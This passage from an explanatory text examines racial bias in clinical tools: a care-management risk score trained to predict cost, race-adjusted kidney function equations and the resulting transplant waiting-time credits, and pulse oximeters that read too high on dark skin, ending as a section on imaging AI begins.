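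The hospital used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so places are limited. The industry estimates that similar scores are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and his co-authors don't name the product they studied, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

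Every year, the software calculated a new score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from a place.

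### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The patients had stated their own race, which researchers in many lending studies have to guess from names and addresses.

A raw comparison of selection rates would not have revealed a problem. Black patients accounted for 12% of the yearly scores but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients' scores qualified automatically, compared with 2.8% of white patients' scores. Anyone applying the four-fifths rule to these rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, if it favoured either group.

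But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. The researchers therefore compared people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient typically had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same cut-off.

The medical measurements showed the same pattern as the count of conditions. At a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Earlier research links differences of this size in blood pressure and diabetes to death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively. The gap is therefore unlikely to come merely from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

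### Right about cost and wrong about health

The score was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year, and its predictions of cost were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the score predicted cost equally well for both groups would have passed it.

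An invented example shows how the same score can be fair on cost and unfair on health. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of care a year for a white patient but only $4,000 for a Black patient, who finds it harder to get to appointments. Suppose also that the score predicts everyone's cost perfectly. Then

$$\text{number of conditions} = \frac{\text{predicted cost}}{\text{cost per condition}}$$

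With a cut-off of $20,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. Care for a Black patient with four conditions costs $16,000, so the hospital passes her over and accepts an equally sick white patient. Everyone with a score of $20,000 costs $20,000, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost. For it to be calibrated for health too, a condition would have to cost the same in both groups. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

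Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses equal. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 against $7,540, because they had more illness. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why Black patients got less care. Even patients with insurance can lack transport or time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. The researchers cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care from Black doctors, which suggests that the relationship with the doctor explains some of the gap.

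Taking race out of the inputs could not prevent this problem, because the software had data on each patient's past costs. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others that advises concentrating on the label, because a score that predicts a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

The choice of inputs can also affect the disparity. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient each have four conditions, but less was spent on the Black patient's care last year. A model that sees only the number of conditions will predict the same cost for both. If its developers add last year's spending, its cost predictions improve, but the Black patient's score falls below the white patient's. Adding race, which some medical formulas have openly used, would have the same effect. *Risk Scores, Label Bias,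 and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the care-management case and finds that when cost is the only label available, leaving out some inputs can make a score both more accurate about need and more equitable. Using a better label is still the more direct fix.

### Two estimates of the harm

News reports often say that correcting the bias would raise a figure from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is the share of Black people among patients above the 97th percentile, and many of those patients never joined the programme. The study's summary describes it as "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread as the share of Black patients who get help.

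The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair were equally ill.

The simulation measures how badly the score was calibrated for health, but it is a poor forecast of what a better score would do. It used the conditions patients turned out to have, which can't be known when a score is calculated. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off never got a place. Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* therefore overstates the finding when it says the researchers concluded that the high-risk group should have been 47% African American.

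A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, but gave each a different label to predict. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

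| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Total costs found in the top 3% | Avoidable costs found | Active chronic conditions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The increase was much smaller than in the simulated swap. The starting share is 14.1% rather than 17.7% because the researchers trained their cost model on this hospital's patients, while Optum had used national data.

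All three models were reasonably good at predicting outcomes they had not been trained on. For example, patients chosen for their predicted conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as those chosen for their total cost. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily think the choice of label hardly mattered.

### How little doctors corrected

Doctors had the chance to correct the score, because the hospital asked them about every patient who scored above the 55th percentile. The programme eventually enrolled patients in 1.3% of the yearly records. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with those that other selection methods would have chosen for the same number of places.

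| How patients get places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among people with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among people with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second row shows what would have happened if doctors had followed the score and otherwise chosen patients at random. Actual enrolment was only 0.9 points higher. The researchers write that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83 in their own test).

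If doctors had chosen the people likely to have the most chronic conditions from each band of scores, 26.9% of the enrolled patients would have been Black, a much larger share than doctors actually enrolled. Doctors had less opportunity to help patients who scored below the 55th percentile, because the hospital did not ask them to consider those patients.

Not all of this can be put down to doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which clinic patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous. A doctor may also have a good reason to pass over a very sick patient. *Implementation of an Interdisciplinary, Team-Based Complex Care Support Health Care Model* describes four clinics where doctors reviewed a list of patients who had often been in hospital. The doctors might leave out someone who already had enough support or was declining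 too quickly to benefit.

### Optum's reply

Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading". In a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it welcomed the finding that its model predicted cost well. It said cost was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use to select patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of each patient.

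The enrolment figures are strong evidence against the last point, because this hospital did consult doctors and the share of Black patients barely changed. Other hospitals may give doctors better information or more time.

Optum later told Undark that the study had judged its tool by "one health system's incorrect use of it". The company said it recommended using the tool to predict costs and did not mean it to help doctors make decisions about care. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement, which described the cost model as one of the things "intended to be used to select patients" for such programmes.

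Obermeyer agreed that the tool predicted cost without bias, but said that everyone involved knew it predicted cost and was still using it to predict risk. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, also asked whether the tool or its use was at fault, and pointed out that the study covered only one medical centre.

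After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients were again sicker than white patients with the same scores. So the poor calibration for health was not limited to one hospital. The national data don't show how other hospitals used the scores to decide who got extra care, and those decisions could have made the harm larger or smaller.

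### Does cost suit a programme meant to save money?

Hospitals have a legitimate interest in cost. The patients in the study had risk-based contracts, under which the hospital bears some of the financial risk if their care is expensive. *Managing high-risk patients* describes a programme at Massachusetts General Hospital that aimed both to improve care and to save money for Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. The programme identified patients partly by their past costs. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to reduce spending.

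An extra-care programme can save money only on treatment that better care would make unnecessary. Suppose one patient takes a cancer drug that costs $100,000 a year, and another has poorly controlled diabetes that will probably put him in hospital at a cost of $20,000. The first patient has a much higher predicted cost. A nurse who checks on both patients each week may prevent the hospital stay but can't make the drug any cheaper.

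Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes don't generally reduce total spending. They mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on services such as primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better label even for a hospital that cares only about money. In the experiment, patients chosen by avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those chosen by total cost. The Black share of the group rose from 14.1% to 21.0%.

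In lending, a less discriminatory alternative usually costs the lender some accuracy, as it did at Upstart. Here the alternative was better at the task that the defence of cost relies on. (The label is still imperfect, since it counts every emergency visit and hospital stay, including some that nobody could have prevented.)

### Neither cost nor illness measures benefit

A deeper objection also applies to the researchers' preferred label. The programme aims to help the patients who will benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that nobody can observe the benefit directly. Developers first replace it with need and then replace need with cost, and each step can introduce an error.

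Suppose the programme prevents one hospital stay for every ten people with six conditions, many of whom are near the end of life, and three for every ten people with four conditions. Enrolling the sickest patients would then prevent fewer hospital stays than enrolling the moderately sick, and the extra illness among Black patients with the same score would not prove that they would benefit more from the programme.

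The objection weakens the claim that Black patients lost a specific amount of benefit, but it doesn't justify using cost as the label, because there is even less reason to think that the most expensive patients benefit most. Much of the extra illness, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, was also the kind that regular attention can plausibly improve.

A hospital could measure the benefit of an extra-care program by filling some of its places by lottery. If 1,000 patients with a wide range of scores and illnesses entered a lottery for 500 places, the hospital could compare later hospital stays between those who won places and those who didn't. It could then see which kinds of patients gained most, and whether that differed by race.

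Some programmes have tried to get closer to this goal. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* describes one in North Carolina that started in 2009 by giving patients points for high costs, certain illnesses and past hospital visits. In 2011 it replaced the points with a measure of whether a patient's costs from potentially preventable hospital visits were higher than expected. It has since worked on predicting "impactability", or how much the programme is likely to help each patient.

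### The trial repair

Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with Optum to fix the score. They kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. In the company's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same original scores. With the new label, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

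The excess is a total, so it depends on how many Black patients the data include, and the percentage is more informative. Even the percentage makes the repair look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers put a measure of health into the label and then judged the result by chronic conditions. The evidence would be more convincing if the new score also reduced the gap in blood pressure or blood sugar. The trial also measured only how the score ranked patients. When the study appeared, Optum had not yet put the new label into its product, and nobody had tested whether it changed who got a place in the program or their health.

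Changing the label may also work better for some patients than others. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares how a model learns from Black and white patients' data under different labels. Among high-risk patients, the difference between the groups was clear when the model predicted cost and disappeared when it predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, a significant difference remained with either label. Developers could run this comparison before choosing a label.

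### Regulators and the use of cost since 2019

The heads of New York's financial services and health departments responded at once, telling UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019 to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare. Two weeks later, the financial services department announced its investigation of the Apple Card.

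According to the letter, the problem was the score's reliance on "historic spending", which is an input. The researchers instead blamed the label, which was the future spending the model was trained to predict. The difference matters for fixing the score, because a company could remove past spending from the inputs and still train its model to predict cost.

California has gone further by changing what its own score predicts. Under the California Advancing and Innovating Medi-Cal Act, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes must reduce racial bias in its risk scores by considering patients' illness as well as their past costs and use of care. The state's Department of Health Care Services describes its new system in *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026). Insurance plans in the programme must use the system from 1 January 2027,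 according to the department's web page *About RSST*.

California's system uses separate models to predict medical crises, social problems and missed care. The missed-care models use signs such as an emergency room visit with no later visit to a primary care doctor. A score trained on cost would tend to rank a patient with that history as low-risk. The department compared the results by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex, and reports that the chosen cut-offs met its fairness standard for every subgroup except one of adults and one of children.

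The system still missed 77% of the adults who went on to have one of the predicted problems, placing only 23% of them in the high-risk group. Much of this is because the department wanted no more than about 10% of members in that group. Of the adults the system flagged, 57% did have a problem. If the group contained exactly 10% of adults, these figures imply that about 25% of all adults had a problem, so even a perfect score would have missed 60% of them.

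Cost is still used elsewhere to build and judge risk models. DHCS writes that most traditional risk models often focus on past cost and use of care. In October 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* reported on a new AI model for choosing patients who need early help. Part of the evidence that the model was better was that its high-risk group cost more on average, $31,078 a year compared with $22,219 under an older method. The article also cites an earlier study whose AI model found 41% of the most expensive patients, compared with 29% for a traditional model.

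These examples show that developers still treat cost as a sign of success, but they don't show how many hospitals use cost to allocate places. Neither result in the article shows whether Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A more accurate prediction of cost could leave any such gap in health unchanged or widen it.

Replacing cost with diagnoses doesn't fully solve the problem, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed someone with diabetes, then checked its scores against a fuller measure of diabetes that included blood tests. The scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. California's system has a similar weakness, because it uses only insurance claims and enrolment records, and not yet clinical records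 such as test results.

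## Tracing a late diagnosis to a formula or a sensor: kidney function and blood oxygen

Clinical measurements could replace costs and diagnoses in a risk score, but only if they are equally accurate for everyone, and two routine ones have not been. For about two decades, American laboratories used equations that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, and the fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen tends to read too high on dark skin. Both errors can make a sick patient look healthier than she is. They are easier to trace than most errors in lending or advertising because researchers can check each number against a slower, more direct measurement.

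### Estimating kidney function from a blood test

Doctors assess kidney function by how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring this directly requires injecting a substance and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Muscular people also have more creatinine, so the equations for estimating kidney function use age and sex as rough proxies for muscle.

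Until 2021 the standard equations also used race. The 2009 version, for a man whose creatinine $c$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, was

$$\text{estimate} = 141\times\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.159\ \text{if Black}$$

For a 45-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8, the equation estimates kidney function at 18.0 if the laboratory records him as white and 20.9 if it records him as Black. This difference could be seen without an outside audit, because the multiplier was in the published equation and many laboratories printed both results on the same report.

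The multiplier was introduced because researchers who measured kidney function directly found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. An equation without race therefore made Black participants' kidneys look worse than they were. The 1999 paper that introduced the first widely used equation explained the difference by asserting that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this claim a misconception without evidence. The 1999 equation came to add 21% to Black patients' estimated kidney function, and the 2009 equation added 16%.

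The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the 1999 adjustment rested partly on studies with few Black patients. The 2009 equation had better support, since 2,601 of the 8,254 people whose data it was based on were Black. But an average difference between two groups doesn't show that muscle is the cause, and it is a poor guide to any particular patient. The equation had only two categories, so a man with one Black parent could have an estimate of 18.0 or 20.9 depending on which one somebody chose.

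### How an estimate of 18 missed the cut-off

In the United States, patients who need a kidney from a deceased donor join a national list, and those who have waited longer generally get offers sooner. Poff (2022) explains the rules in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, a briefing for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the list. A patient can register at any time, but waiting time starts to count only when the patient's estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below or the patient begins dialysis, in which a machine does the kidneys' work.

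The man in the example would start to gain waiting time with an estimate of 18.0 but not with one of 20.9. With the multiplier, a Black patient reached the cut-off of 20 only when the unadjusted estimate had fallen to 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159). If a patient's kidneys lost 2 points of function a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 would take about 16 months.

The delay could begin much earlier. Doctors diagnose moderate to severe kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for more than three months. With the multiplier, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall below 51.8 for the same diagnosis based on the estimate alone, so the patient might see a specialist and register later. These earlier delays are harder to measure than the one at the cut-off, because a referral also depends on the doctor, the patient's insurance and whether anyone ordered a blood test.

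### Removing race moved the errors

The multiplier treated patients differently because of their race, so its defenders had to show that it made the estimates more accurate. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues tested this in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), using data from 4,050 people whose kidney function other researchers had measured directly. They compared the 2009 equation, the same equation without its multiplier, and a new equation fitted to the original data without race.

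| Equation | Typical error for Black participants | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function, which supports the critics. But dropping the multiplier made the equation underestimate it by more. Refitting the equation without race split that error between the groups. The gap between the groups' errors is 7.6 points for both equations without race, compared with 3.2 for the old one. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black people in the data used for fitting, from none to all. This changed each group's error but not the gap between the groups.

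The 2021 equation gives the man with a creatinine level of 3.8 an estimate of 19.1, whatever his race. A Black patient like him now reaches the cut-off of 20 sooner than before, and a white patient slightly later.

Whether the new equation is fairer therefore depends on how fairness is defined. It gives the same estimate to any two people of the same age and sex with the same blood result. But it is less well calibrated, because Black people with a given estimate now have better kidney function, on average, than other people with that estimate. Some drugs are unsafe for people with weak kidneys, so an estimate that is too high can expose a white patient to a harmful drug. One that is too low can deprive a Black patient of a useful drug, although it can also help them qualify for a transplant.

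Obayemi and colleagues report that some specialists thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to sort people into Black and non-Black. A task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended the 2021 equation.

The accuracy figures are less reliable for judging effects on the transplant list than they look. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test data had measured kidney function below 30, so the table mostly covers healthier people. The size of the old equation's error also depended on how kidney function was measured directly. When the researchers adjusted for differences between methods, the 2009 equation was accurate for Black participants and too low for everyone else, though the gap between the groups remained 3.2 points. These average errors are also small compared with the errors for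 individuals. With every creatinine equation, 10% to 15% of estimates were more than 30% away from the measured value.

The European laboratory federation instead supports the 2009 equation without the values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but by Inker's figures it is the worst of the three options for Black patients. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compares participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin with other participants. Their kidney function appeared better by 3 to 5 points with the 2009 multiplier, but worse by 9 to 10 points without it or with the 2021 equation. Only direct measurement can show which result is right.

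A second blood test, for cystatin C, could settle much of the dispute. The kidneys also filter this protein, and its level depends much less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, had smaller errors for Black participants and a smaller gap between Black and other participants. More than 90% of its estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review that pooled several tests of such equations, found the same average error, 1.8 points, for Black and other participants when equations used both substances, but the figure for Black participants is much less certain. Inker and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few laboratories measured cystatin C routinely and that cheaper, faster tests would help. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports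 that even the simpler switch to the 2021 creatinine equation has been uneven across American health systems.

### Giving back the lost time

From 27 July 2022, the transplant network barred equations that use race. This helped future patients, but people already on the list kept the start dates the old equations had given them. The network's board therefore approved a second rule. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had to look for Black patients whose waiting time should have started earlier and apply to have it backdated.

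The committees that wrote the rule disagreed about patients who had qualified by starting dialysis. Some members wanted to exclude them, arguing that many patients of every race reach a transplant programme late, so it would be unfair to compensate only Black patients for late referral. Others replied that an inflated estimate could itself have caused the late referral. They compromised by requiring evidence that the multiplier had kept a patient's estimate above 20. A patient whose old record shows 22 with race and 19 without it qualifies, but a patient with 14 and 11 does not, because both figures were already below 20.

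The credit can still be larger than the delay the equation caused. Normally, a low estimate counts only from the day a patient registers, but backdated credit can start earlier. Suppose a Black patient's estimate without race fell to 20 in 2018, her estimate with race fell to 20 in 2019, and she registered in 2021. She gets three years of credit. The multiplier directly accounts for one of them, and the other two are fair compensation only if the multiplier also delayed her referral. A white patient who registered two years late for some other reason gets no credit. Poff writes that the committees wanted the waiting time of affected Black candidates to reflect their kidney function, regardless of when they registered.

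In the first year, programmes obtained waiting-time credits for 13,528 patients, according to the network's own figures (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*). By June 2025 the total was 21,119, with a median credit of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The average was higher, about 2.4 years, because a few patients received very large credits. The largest credit in the first year was 21 years.

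### Did more Black patients get kidneys?

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the credited patients received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have had a transplant anyway, so to judge whether the policy worked, Khazanchi and colleagues needed to estimate what would have happened without it.

They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a policy, extends it forward, and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. If transplants had been running at a steady 40 per 1,000 listings and rose to 45 when the policy began, the estimated effect would be 5 per 1,000. That would hold even if the rate later drifted down, because the method separates the initial jump from the slope that follows. Comparing the averages before and after would mix the two.

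The jump was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and a statistically insignificant 0.6 for all other candidates. If hospitals had started to transplant more kidneys in 2023 for unrelated reasons, both groups should have benefited.

The method cannot rule out some other change at about the same time that helped only Black candidates, but this is less likely because HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from living donors in either group. A living donor usually gives a kidney to a particular person, who doesn't need a high place on the list, so a policy that worked through waiting time should not have affected these transplants. The policy also started less abruptly than the method ideally requires. Howell's figures show only 145 credits in the first two months and 2,320 in June 2023, so the effect must have built up gradually.

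An analysis by the registry that tracks American transplants also supports this. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, compared the 14 months before and after the policy began, adjusting for characteristics such as age, insurance and time on dialysis. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black adults but not for similar adults of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling for everyone, with no apparent difference between the groups after the policy began. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients. This is plausible, since patients usually live longer with a transplant than on dialysis, but the mortality figures don't yet show it.

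In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, a patients' charity, stresses that transplants for other groups did not fall. But the policy created no new kidneys. Black patients made up 31% of the candidates in the study, so if the supply had stayed fixed, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 for them would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for the others. A growing supply may have offset that loss, but the lack of a statistically significant change for other groups doesn't prove that nobody waited longer than they otherwise would have.

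After the initial rise, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Garimella suggests that the policy had already made up for the past disadvantage and could do no more. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for other candidates fell equally fast. On these figures, Black candidates kept the advantage they gained from the policy, while something else reduced transplant rates for everybody.

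### Patients without old blood tests

By January 2024, all 230 active kidney programmes had certified that they had checked their lists and applied for every credit due. The network had chosen not to collect the names of patients whom programmes judged ineligible, so the certificates cannot be used to work out how many patients the programmes missed. Poff explains that asking for the names would have required another public consultation and delayed the policy.

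Obayemi and colleagues reported what happened to the 274 Black patients whom the network listed for review at one hospital, Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of these, 109 got waiting time back, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the waiting list and 9 had died. The remaining 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. The hospital had to find a result dated before the patient's current start date that was above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or lower without it. Such results were often in the files of another clinic or a commercial laboratory. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some health systems erased the old estimates that used race, which patients need as evidence.

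Some of the 104 may not have been owed time. Some may have had no blood test until their kidneys had nearly failed, and a test at the right moment might have shown that the multiplier made no difference. But people who saw doctors least often are the least likely to have old records, so the repair probably worked best for Black patients who already had better access to care. Some committee members had foreseen this problem and doubted that programmes could find old results for patients on dialysis.

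The national pattern is similar. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a credit in the first year and that the share varied between hospitals (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). Schold thinks some hospitals may have been better at finding records or may have had more patients who qualified. A low rate at a single hospital therefore isn't proof of neglect. A fairer test would sample uncredited patients at hospitals with low rates, search outside laboratories for their results, and count how many should have qualified.

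The policy's corrected start dates also did not help people who never joined the list, such as those whose doctors never referred them. Garimella regards getting onto the list as the main remaining barrier.

### A sensor that reads too high on dark skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than blood that doesn't. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood from the arteries into the finger, so slightly less light gets through. The device divides the dip in red light by the dip in infrared, each measured as a fraction of the total light, and converts this ratio into a percentage of oxygen using a calibration curve. The manufacturer obtained the curve by testing volunteers and also measuring the oxygen in their arterial blood.

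Skin colour has some effect on the comparison, although in theory pigment should cancel out because it absorbs the same amount of light between heartbeats as during them. A textbook approximation of the curve is 110 minus 25 times the ratio, so a true level of 90% should give a ratio of 0.80. If pigment distorts the light enough to lower the ratio to 0.72, the device shows 92%. A curve fitted mostly to people with light skin produces this kind of error for everyone else.

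In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with tests of arterial blood taken from the same patients within ten minutes. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which doctors usually find reassuring, they counted how often the blood test showed an oxygen level below 88%, which is dangerously low. This happened in 11.7% of the pairs from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from white patients (99 of 2,778). In a second set of patients, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

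These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, not the share of low-oxygen cases that were missed. They depend partly on how many patients in each group had low oxygen, so if the Black patients were sicker, that could explain some of the gap even if the sensor were equally accurate for both groups. Doctors also order arterial tests mainly for people they are worried about, which makes hidden low oxygen look more common than it is among patients in general. The hospitals recorded race, which is only a proxy for skin colour. The comparison is strong evidence that the readings were less safe for Black patients, but it doesn't measure precisely how much skin pigment distorts them.

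In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues (2022) examined how the error affected treatment eligibility among patients with COVID-19. Patients qualified for certain drugs if their oxygen fell to 94% or below. Among patients who had both measurements, the oximeter overestimated oxygen by 1.2 percentage points more for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers used the relationship between the two measurements to predict the true levels of patients who had only oximeter readings, and identified 1,903 who had probably qualified before the oximeter showed it. For 451 of them, the oximeter never gave a qualifying reading, and more than half of these patients were Black. Among the rest, Black patients waited a median of one hour longer than white patients for a qualifying reading.

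An extra hour is unlikely to matter much in most cases. The patients whom the oximeter never identified are the greater concern, because they might have had no treatment at all. But their true oxygen levels are predictions, and a doctor can notice that someone is struggling to breathe whatever the oximeter shows.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had advised manufacturers since 2013 to test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Two people are far too few to detect an error of one or two points. In January 2025 the agency proposed guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 people and require a range of skin tones, which testers would assess by colour rather than race. The proposal covers evidence for devices that companies want to sell, so it would not by itself replace the oximeters already in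 hospitals. It also leaves out most oximeters sold to the public for general fitness.

The problem also occurs with newer equipment and outside American hospitals. In the *BMJ* in January 2026, Daniel Martin and colleagues reported on five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had supplied to people with COVID-19 at home. They tested the devices on about 900 intensive care patients and measured skin tone directly, which avoids the weakest point in the earlier research. On darker skin, the devices read about one percentage point higher and missed more cases of low oxygen.

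### Software that uses these numbers

The kidney equation is a short formula with a multiplier that anyone can read, and the oximeter is a light sensor with a conversion curve, so neither error came from artificial intelligence. But hospitals feed the results of both into software, and a program that uses a result without correcting it will have the same error in its output.

Suppose a hospital's warning system alerts a nurse whenever a patient's oximeter reading falls below 92%. It would not alert the nurse to a Black patient whose true level is 90% but whose oximeter shows 92%. If the hospital then checked the system against its own oximeter records, it would find no mistake, because the records contain the same wrong reading. A learned model has the same weakness if its developers use oximeter readings as both an input and a label. Like the care-management score, which predicted cost,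 it can predict the recorded number perfectly and still be wrong about the patient. To find the error, the hospital or developers would have to compare the readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood.

Changing a formula can also cause errors in software built on the old one. A model trained on kidney estimates from before 2021 was trained on figures that included the multiplier. When the laboratory switches equations, Black patients' estimates drop and everyone else's rise, although nobody's kidneys have changed. A hospital should therefore recalculate the old estimates from the stored creatinine results and retrain or retest the model before relying on it.

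A better sensor would reduce the oximeter's error without anyone recording the patient's race, as a second blood test would for kidney function estimates. Subtracting a point or two from Black patients' oximeter readings would repeat the reasoning behind the kidney multiplier. It would also use a worse proxy than necessary, since skin tone varies widely among people of the same race and a device can measure it.

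## Comparing missed diagnoses in AI that reads X-rays and skin photographs

Researchers could trace the errors in kidney function estimates to a formula and those in blood oxygen readings to a sensor. A model that reads medical images has no race multiplier to look up, so researchers usually start by counting how many sick people in each group it labels as healthy. Most results so far come from research datasets of old images with diagnoses attached. They show how a model performs on those images, but much less about harm to patients in care.

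### Counting missed cases

In an invented example, a model gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for disease. Doctors promptly read any X-ray that scores above a cut-off, so the missed-case rate is the share of sick people whose X-rays score at or below it.

| | Sick people | Missed | Missed-case rate | Healthy people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, cut-off 50 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 120 of 800 (15%) |
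| Women, cut-off 50 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Women, cut-off 40 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 162 of 900 (18%) |

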